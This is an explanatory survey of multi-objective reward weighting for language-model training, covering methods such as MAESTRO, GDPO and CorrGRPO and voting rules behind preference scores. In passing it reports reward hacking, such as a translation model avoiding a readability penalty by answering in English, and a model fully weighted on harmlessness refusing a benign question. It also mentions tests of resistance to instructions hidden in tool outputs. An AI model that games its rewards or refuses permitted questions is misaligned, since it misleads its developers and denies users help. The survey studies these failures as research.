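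MAESTRO changes how it samples weightings during training. It first samples all weightings evenly. At each step, it tests the model on eight prompts with sampled weights and shifts the sampling towards the weightings that earned the lowest returns. It then trains the model with PPO on 64 prompts, using weights from the updated distribution. When choosing which weightings to favour, MAESTRO uses each answer's approximate rank within the batch instead of its raw reward, so that a reward with large values doesn't dominate.

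Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO with Llama 2 7B on two sets of assistant prompts, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows averages over five seeds, except for the training costs. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible rewards the front covers. The other results are each method's weighted score under the weighting where it performed worst.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Worst weighting, harmless–helpful | Worst weighting, humour–helpful | Worst weighting, summary–faithful |
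|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |

(Panacea builds the weights into extra layers of the model and samples them from a fixed distribution. The GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.)

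MAESTRO clearly outperformed the other methods on the assistant prompts. On summaries, its hypervolume was almost the same as Bone Soups' (1.478 against 1.470), and three of the other four methods did better on their worst weighting. Lee and colleagues explain that the two summary rewards are nearly independent, which leaves little trade-off to learn.

Training a separate model for each of eleven weightings took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per model. MAESTRO learned the whole range in roughly the GPU time of one such run, and it matched or beat the separate models. A model trained to its optimum for one set of weights can't be beaten on those weights, so the separate models were probably undertrained. Training them longer might reverse the result, but it would take more GPU hours.

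MAESTRO treats weightings with low returns as difficult, but a low return doesn't always mean the model has more to learn. Suppose the model can only give the full instructions or refuse. A perfect policy earns 1 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 0.5 when the weights are equal. Sampling by lowest return would keep favouring equal weights after the policy had nothing left to learn there. The shortfall from the best possible score would be a better guide, but measuring it would require training a separate model for each weighting.

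Two checks suggest that the model learned to follow weights and wasn't just fitting its reward models. MAESTRO kept its lead on harmlessness and helpfulness when new reward models scored its answers. A model trained on one pair of objectives could also shift the balance between another pair when Lee and colleagues changed only the instruction. Under the same instructions, its answers covered a range of rewards four to five times as wide as the untrained model's.

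The trade-offs can be crude. One prompt asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed several. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness were built on GPT-2, and answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the results may not hold for longer answers and better reward models.

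### How few models can cover many weightings

A developer who prefers separate models may not need many, because the best model for one weighting of the objectives is often nearly the best for similar weightings. Kim and colleagues' PALM algorithm uses this to look for a small collection of models that includes a nearly optimal one for every weighting.

PALM first lays out a grid of candidate weightings, then trains a new model for a weighting only if it can't prove that an existing model is good enough. The proof relies on an upper bound: the best achievable score at a mixture of two weightings can't exceed the same mixture of their best scores. For example, if the best score is 0.9 with all the weight on helpfulness and also 0.9 with all the weight on harmlessness, the best score with equal weights is at most 0.9. An existing model that scores 0.85 with equal weights is therefore within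 6% of the best, and PALM doesn't need a new run. At the end, PALM discards any model that the others make redundant.

For $d$ objectives, the number of models in the final collection is at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

where $\mu$ and $\alpha$ set how close to optimal the models must be. The bound is very loose. With two objectives, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it allows 557 models while guaranteeing scores only within 20% of the best, apart from a further fixed error. The experiments needed far fewer.

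| Task | Objectives | Candidate weightings | Models obtained | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant prompts | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer prompts | 4 of 19 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

These are the largest collections Kim and colleagues report for each task. In the safety and assistant tasks, the "models" are settings for combining existing models during text generation, so adding one doesn't require a training run. In most cases, these collections came closer to the best score for each weighting than equally large collections built from evenly spaced or random weights. The comparison favours PALM somewhat because, unlike PALM, the alternatives obtained no models beyond those they kept.

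For HelpSteer prompts, Kim and colleagues chose four reward scores, out of 19, that overlapped little with each other. The resulting models did only moderately worse when tested on weightings of all 19. Many of the 19 scores probably measure similar things, as correctness and helpfulness do in the HelpSteer2 ratings.

A small collection also lets a developer read the models' answers before choosing weights. Kim and colleagues asked models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model with equal weights gave nearly the same answer as one with all the weight on a single objective. PALM instead selected weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced an answer different from those at both extremes. However, PALM guarantees only that the weighted score is close to the best, and answers with similar scores can still differ in ways that matter to a user.

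### Combining policies instead of rewards

The methods so far combine rewards or merge separately trained models. Liang, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) that combining rewards before each update is a mistake. They say that differences in scale make the weights unreliable and that conflicting objectives pull the same update in different directions. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and combines them when generating text.

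PRISM also trains a negative policy, which learns to produce answers that fail on at least one objective. The combined policy makes an answer likelier if the policies for the individual rewards favour it, and less likely if the negative policy does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{\prod_k \pi_k^+(y \mid x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(y \mid x)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Here $\pi_k^+$ is the policy for reward $k$, $\pi^-$ is the negative policy, and the developer can change $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ after training. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects the policy. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix, so the shared model doesn't learn to write bad answers.

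In theory, this makes the same trade-off as combining rewards. Liang and colleagues derive the formula by maximising a weighted sum of rewards minus a KL penalty and a penalty for failing any objective. Without the negative policy, ideal training would give the same result as an ordinary weighted sum, and would reject general advice on sleeping tablets for the same reason.

The negative policy can change that. Suppose the penalty is 1 minus the lower reward, and both rewards have equal weight. The full instructions and the refusal then each score $0.5 - 0.5\gamma$, and general advice scores $0.45 - 0.1\gamma$, so general advice scores highest whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.125. The negative policy therefore has much the same effect as the minimum rule, and the developer can adjust its strength without retraining.

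Liang and colleagues' main practical claim is that separate policies learn better than a single policy with a combined reward. They tested this on science questions, with one reward for correct answers and another for the required format. Each method's score was the average of its format score, its accuracy and the share of answers that met both requirements. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, their separate-policy method, PRISM, scored 62.7, compared with 45.0 for the best method that combined rewards. With Qwen2.5 3B, the lead was only 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the paper gives a lead of 8.0 points, but one of its averages doesn't match its component scores, and recalculating it reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

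Most of the large gain with DeepSeek-R1 came from formatting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 81% of PRISM's answers had the required format, compared with 26% for the strongest competing method. The difference in accuracy was smaller, 33% compared with 28%. Correctness and format don't conflict much, so this experiment provides little evidence about objectives that do.

PRISM also needs more computation. With three rewards, it has to run four policies for every token, though it can run them in parallel. It combines the policies one token at a time, which doesn't exactly reproduce the formula for whole answers. A token can be fairly likely under every policy and still lead to an answer that is very unlikely under one of them.

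## Keeping objective weights effective during training

In a weighted sum, a reward's influence on training depends on its weight, on how much it varies among answers to the same prompt, and on whether the trainer normalises the rewards before or after adding them. A reward with a weight of 0.7 therefore often has no more influence than one with a weight of 0.3.

### Spread changes the weights

A reward that is the same for every answer in a group disappears when the trainer subtracts the mean, whatever its weight. More generally, the rewards that vary most have the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure this influence by the correlation between a reward and the final advantage. For large groups and uncorrelated rewards, with the weights included, GRPO gives

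$$\text{corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ among the answers to a prompt. In their example, one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5. With equal weights, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Even with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in favour of the first reward, they are only 0.42 and 0.91.

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into easy Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which penalised difficult Japanese words. When they added the rewards without first normalising each one, the model learned to avoid the penalty by not writing in Japanese. In one example, it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's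 only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, the figure was 68.8%.

### Differences that a sum removes

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, describes a related problem. Suppose a trainer samples two answers to a prompt and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and another 1 if its format is right, for a total of 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantages of the lower-scoring and higher-scoring answers.

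| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 / +0.71 | −0.5 / +0.5 | −0.71 / +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 / +0.71 | −1 / +1 | −1.41 / +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 / +0.71 | −0.5 / +0.5 | −0.71 / +0.71 |

(These figures use $G-1$ in the standard deviation. With $G$, each 0.71 becomes 1 and each 1.41 becomes 2.)

GRPO gives an answer that wins on both checks the same advantage as one that wins on a single check, because it divides by the standard deviation. The same division cancels a question's value factor.

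GRPO's normalization can also cancel an objective's weight. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and two answers are equally accurate but only one is brief. Their total rewards differ by 0.1, which GRPO converts to advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages would be the same if the answers differed only in accuracy. So whenever answers tie on accuracy, brevity gets a full-sized update, however small its weight.

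GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, changes the order of the steps:

1. **Normalise each reward.** For each prompt, subtract the group's mean for reward $k$ and divide by the group's standard deviation for that reward. This gives a separate advantage $A_k$ for each reward.
2. **Apply the weights and add.** For each answer, compute $A_{\text{sum}} = w_1A_1 + \dots + w_KA_K$.
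3. **Normalise over the batch.** Subtract the mean of $A_{\text{sum}}$ over all answers to all prompts in the batch, and divide by its standard deviation.

In the brevity example, after the second step, a difference in brevity now gives ±0.07 and a difference in accuracy gives ±0.64. The third step divides both by the same number, so their ratio stays at 9 to 1. This step keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards, and some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it. *MO-GRPO* had already proposed normalising each reward separately, but without the third step.

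Liu and colleagues also count how many different advantages each method can produce, and present GDPO's higher count as a strength. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, likewise shows that if the trainer adds the rewards first, answers with equal totals always get equal advantages. But a developer who gives two rewards equal weights may want equal totals to be treated equally. Suppose one of four answers is accurate but long, two are brief but wrong, and the last is neither accurate nor brief. With equal weights, the first three each have a total of 1. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the accurate answer +0.63 and each brief one +0.37, because accuracy was rarer in this group. In effect, GDPO divides each stated weight by the reward's standard deviation, so the objectives' relative weights change from prompt to prompt.

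### How GDPO performed

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must choose a software function and fill in its inputs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and its share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9%.

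GRPO without the division did worse, with 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers, probably because the rewards have unequal ranges. Correctness can differ by 6 points between answers but format by only 1, so without the division, format gets a small update even when it is the only reward that varies. Putting both rewards on a 0-to-1 scale might have prevented the failure. However, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that dropping the division helped with a noisy preference score, so trainers may not always need it.

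For mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens long. The table shows the results on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

| Model | Accuracy (%): untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over-long answers (%): untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
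| Qwen3 4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but every trained model was less accurate than before training, in exchange for much shorter answers. The evidence for GDPO's lead in accuracy is weak for the two larger models. This AIME test has only 30 problems, so the 7B model's lead of 2.9 points amounts to less than one problem, and on four easier benchmarks GDPO and GRPO each won two. The evidence is clearer in the 1.5B model's training curves, where correctness started falling after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

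When models were trained to write code with three rewards, the two methods produced programs that passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often. Liang and colleagues, who prefer to train a separate policy for each reward, object that GDPO still adds the rewards' advantages together before each update, so conflicting objectives can interfere.

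### Easy rewards and hard ones

Some rewards remain easier to earn than others even after each is normalised. A model can satisfy a length limit by stopping sooner, but it needs new skill to solve more competition problems. In the mathematics runs with the 1.5B model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell.

The obvious remedy is to reduce the weight on length, which Liu and colleagues tried with the 7B model. They also tried a conditional reward, which pays for length only if the answer is correct:

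$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and has at most 4,000 tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each cell of the table gives AIME accuracy, then the share of over-long answers, both in per cent.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
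| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Cutting the weight on the ordinary length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. A lower weight makes the model learn the limit more slowly, but it still learned it within 500 steps. Under GRPO, the weight also cancels whenever all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, because length is then the only reward that varies.

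The conditional reward had a much larger effect. With GDPO and equal weights, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under an ordinary sum with equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. The conditional reward gives the short wrong answer 0, so the model gets no reward for stopping early with a wrong answer.

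Liu and colleagues say that changing the weights also has more predictable effects once the length reward is conditional. This is true of GRPO, where the share of over-long answers rises steadily from 29% to 51% as the length reward's weight falls. With GDPO, however, the share jumps from 12% to 32% at the first reduction and then hardly changes.

A conditional reward suits objectives with a clear order of priority. If a developer rewarded harmlessness only when an answer was helpful, a harmless refusal would get the same reward as a harmful answer that didn't help. The model also has to be able to meet the condition. If brevity is rewarded only when an answer is correct, the model gets no reward for brevity on a question it never answers correctly.

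### CorrGRPO and overlapping rewards

GDPO changes how rewards trade off within a group. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, a paper from September, keep the stated weights and change only the divisor:

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,j} - \bar r_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is reward $k$ for answer $j$, $\bar r_k$ is the group's mean for that reward, and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group. The correlation of a reward with itself counts as 1, or as 0 if the reward doesn't vary.

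GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, so one reward with a large range can determine the size of every update. In an example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total's variance. Replacing the standard deviation with correlations reduces the divisor from 3.9 to 2.3. This enlarges all the advantages for that prompt by the same factor, so their order doesn't change, and the reward with the large range still dominates the numerator.

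The two methods treat correlated rewards differently. In the two-answer example, CorrGRPO gives advantages of ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1. For totals of 0 and 2, the difference in the numerator doubles, but the divisor also doubles because the rewards are perfectly correlated, so the advantages are still ±0.5. CorrGRPO therefore brings back the tie that GDPO was designed to break. Hu and colleagues regard agreement between rewards as repetition, and counting the same reward twice shouldn't double the update. This makes sense for "the program runs" and "the program passes its tests", since a program can't pass without running, but it makes less sense for accuracy and safety, which are separate achievements.

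Hu and colleagues compared the methods on Python programming with seven rewards, many of them overlapping. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model solved 47.6% of problems, averaged over four benchmarks. It solved 51.5% after CorrGRPO, 48.9% after GDPO and 47.3% after GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the best average at three smaller sizes. But using CorrGRPO's divisor in GDPO's final step lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 48.9% to 48.2%, so the gains from the two methods don't seem to combine.

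The tool-calling and security experiments compared CorrGRPO only with GRPO. One security test scores models on both completing the user's task and resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. CorrGRPO raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 60% to 90%, but made almost no difference to an 8-billion-parameter one. The paper reports one figure per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

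CorrGRPO can also produce very large advantages when objectives conflict. Suppose each of four answers earns exactly one of two rewards, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each reward goes to two answers. The correlation is −1, so the four terms under the square root add up to 0. The published code then divides by 0.001, which turns a difference of 0.1 from the mean into an advantage of about 100. Developers with conflicting objectives can limit this by setting a higher minimum for the divisor.

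### SAW and rewards that have stopped varying

Another objection to GDPO is that it can amplify noise in rewards that the model has nearly mastered. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, June 2026) gives an example in which one reward is close to its maximum for every answer and varies only by noise of about 0.05. GDPO stretches this noise to ±1.41, almost as large as the other reward's real signal, and reverses the order of two answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this objection by proving that, under GRPO, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, other things being equal.

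SAW, or stage-aware dynamic weighting, gives less weight to such rewards. It computes each reward's coefficient of variation over the batch, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and sets the weights in proportion:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

Trainers can apply these weights to the raw rewards in GRPO or to the separate advantages in GDPO. The effects on tool calling were small.

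| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

At the 3B model size, GDPO did worse than GRPO, although Liu et al. found the opposite with the same training data and an earlier version of the benchmark. The figures average four evaluations rather than four training runs, so the differences could easily be due to chance. On summaries scored out of 20, SAW raised GRPO from 18.2 to 18.8 and GDPO from 18.8 to 19.1. SAW lengthened each training step by less than 3%, while a rival method that compares the rewards' gradients more than doubled it. He et al. tested SAW with only two rewards.

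SAW can also override a developer's priorities, even when developers multiply its weights by their own. Suppose a model earns a safety reward 99% of the time and a helpfulness reward 50% of the time. Their coefficients of variation, which SAW uses as weights, are 0.10 and 1. If the developer wants safety to count five times as much, the combined weights are 0.5 and 1, so helpfulness still counts twice as much as safety. Yet the 1% of answers that are unsafe may be the ones that matter most. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also reduces the weight of nearly mastered rewards, but it uses an adjustable exponent, and setting that exponent to zero gives GDPO.

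*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) argues that GDPO already gives too little weight to rewards that rarely vary. Under idealised GDPO, a reward's share of the average squared advantage is proportional to the fraction of groups in which it varies. If safety varies in 5% of groups and helpfulness in 80%, then with equal weights safety contributes one-sixteenth as much as helpfulness. SAW would often reduce safety's contribution further. A rarely varying reward deserves more weight if its remaining variation reflects rare but real failures, and less if it is noise, but we can't tell which from its standard deviation.

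### Length penalties that make training collapse

When a small penalty gets a full-sized update, training can fail altogether. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, another paper from June, trained Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics using GRPO and rewards of the form

$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning, and $L$ is the maximum length. A format reward, which was the same in every design, is omitted from the notation. The second term adds a bonus for short correct answers, and the third penalizes wrong ones.

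Every run with $\beta$ above zero collapsed. With $\beta = 0.01$, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 88.8% to 65.8% over 1,200 steps, and average length fell from 5,553 to 901 tokens. With $\beta = 0$, one run ended at 84.4% and 2,255 tokens, but another collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens.

Lee and colleagues argue that the penalty on wrong answers causes the collapse by pushing the model to shorten them until it stops reasoning. But their printed formula penalizes short wrong answers more, because $1-\ell/L$ is larger for short answers. Apart from the failed run with $\beta=0$, only one of the six collapsed designs with formulas in the paper penalizes longer wrong answers more. Either the printed formulas differ from the code or the explanation is wrong.

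All of these designs give a higher reward to shorter correct answers, which may be the real cause. When all 16 answers to a question are correct, only length differs, and GRPO's division cancels the 0.3, so a bonus of 0.003 would push the model towards shorter answers just as hard. This would also explain why one run collapsed with no penalty on wrong answers. A fixed limit such as Liu and colleagues' 4,000 tokens is safer, because an answer already under the limit gains nothing by becoming shorter.

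Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives the bonus only for correct answers and compares each answer's length with the running average for recent correct answers. It increases the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy drops by two percentage points or more. The model finished at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training, though accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results come from a single run of one small model, and one of the two runs with a fixed bonus also stayed fairly stable, so more runs would be needed to show that ACOER reliably prevents collapse.

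### Checking that the weights work

Developers can't reliably guess which reward will level off first. In the image-classification experiments in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026), the format reward levelled off early. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off first and the format reward much later. A few measurements during training show whether the stated weights are having their intended effect.

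1. **Log every reward separately.** For each one, record the mean, the standard deviation within groups, and the share of groups in which it varies. A rising total can hide a fall in correctness behind a gain in brevity.
2. **Correlate each reward with the final advantage.** This is Ichihara and colleagues' measure of influence, and it takes almost no computation. If a reward with a weight of 0.7 has a lower correlation than one with a weight of 0.3, its small spread is probably cancelling its weight.
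3. **Watch for groups in which the total doesn't vary.** In Lee and colleagues' stable runs, these made up less than 35% of groups. In the collapsing runs, they passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. The exact thresholds may differ for other models, but a sharp rise is a reason to pause training and read some answers.
4. **Change one weight and train again.** Halve it, double it, and measure the behaviour it should affect on prompts outside the training set. Repeating a run with the original weights shows how much the behaviour changes by chance.

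If the behaviour doesn't change, the developer can usually tell from the log what to adjust. If a reward has reached its maximum, a stricter target or a conditional reward will change the behaviour more than a new weight. If a reward varies in very few groups, the developer can sample more prompts on which the model sometimes fails. If it varies often but by small amounts, normalising it separately will give its weight more effect, provided the variation isn't mostly noise.

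## When people disagree about the values

Even when a weight works as intended in training, someone has to choose it, and people often state different values. A developer can average their numbers, take the median, protect the group that fares worst, look for a bargain between groups, or keep separate models. Pooling everyone's choices into a single preference score still applies a voting rule, usually without anyone having chosen that rule.

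### The vote inside a preference score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a score fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative $z$. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one:

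$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the answer with the highest Borda count gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every answer its own score.

Suppose 60% of people rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Everyone chooses according to their ranking, and all pairs come up equally often.

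| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Training on this score favours B, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. The fitted scores predict that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% choose A.

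There is a case for B, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of choice as favouring broad acceptability, and notes the standard complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

The result also depends heavily on which answers people happened to see, and this is harder to defend. If they compared only A and B, A would win. Adding C, which everyone likes less than B, makes B the winner once C accounts for more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this can easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer then has to define which answers count as similar.

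Data cleaning can change the rule too. Many developers replace the split votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the score. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote. A wins under that rule here, so a step that looks like noise removal reverses the outcome.

Ratings add information that none of these rules can use. Suppose the first group rates A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the second rates B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. A averages 0.92 and B averages 0.46, because the first group rates B very low while the second still rates A fairly high. If the first group rated B at 0.9 instead, B would average 0.94 and beat A, but neither group's ranking would change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons,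 whereas ordinary regression on ratings does. Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result for prompts that differ in importance.

Even without ratings, a developer can learn more by recording who made each choice. With only one comparison per person, the developer can't tell a population in which everyone is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of views, under mild conditions on how preferences vary.

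Disagreement can still be detected if nobody kept those records. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of scores to each answer instead of a single score, and a wide range indicates that people judge the answer by different standards. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where half of the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

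Combining the data also led to safety errors. An ordinary preference model trained on the combined data scored the unsafe answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. In the better of two versions, scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### How much a preference score can lose

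Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far training on choices can fall short of what people would get if the developer knew their ratings. They define a method's distortion as

$$\text{distortion} = \sup \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

where the supremum runs over all the populations that their model allows. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, people get a third of the satisfaction they could have had.

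In the model, each person has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every answer. A person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y_1) - u(y_2)))$, where $\eta$ sets how reliably people choose the answer with higher utility. At $\eta = 5$, someone picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, but an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only 62% of the time. Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately, and their main bounds assume unlimited comparisons. Instead of the usual KL penalty, they set a maximum KL divergence from the starting language model.

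| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about $\eta/2$ | at least about $\eta/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

RLHF here means fitting one preference score and training on it. Nash learning skips the score and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy within the KL limit. In the example with A, B and C, it would choose A.

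Some loss is unavoidable because choices understate strong preferences. Let $\eta$ be 5, and suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The special answer wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer, so all answers appear tied in the data. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

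The exponential loss under RLHF occurs in a more unusual set-up. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model almost never gives. Again with $\eta = 5$, 97.5% of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 2.5% value only B, at 1. B beats C in 3.1% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.0%, so B gets a higher score than A. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to C, leaving only A and B as options. The policy therefore moves towards B, which has an average utility of 0.025, compared with 0.195 for A.

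Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also worked on the earlier paper, replied a year later in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives. They study RLHF with clipped rewards and let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the starting model. In a representative case, the distortion is of order $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. With no mismatch it is of order $\eta$, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor.

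The two papers are compatible, because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and left open what happens without one. The reply is reassuring for RLHF developers who collect fresh comparisons of the current model's own answers. Those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers have more reason to take the original warning seriously, though *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Both results concern average utility, so a method with no distortion could still serve a minority badly.

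### Rules for combining ratings

Once people have rated the answers, the developer can openly choose the rule for combining their ratings. In this hypothetical example, three equal-sized groups rate four answers to a question about disciplining a child.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Median | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
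| E | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| G | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Averaging selects D because the first two groups' gains outweigh the third's loss. The median selects E, and would still select it no matter how much group 3 hated it. Max-min, which chooses the answer with the highest minimum score, selects G, although G is the worst option for groups 1 and 2.

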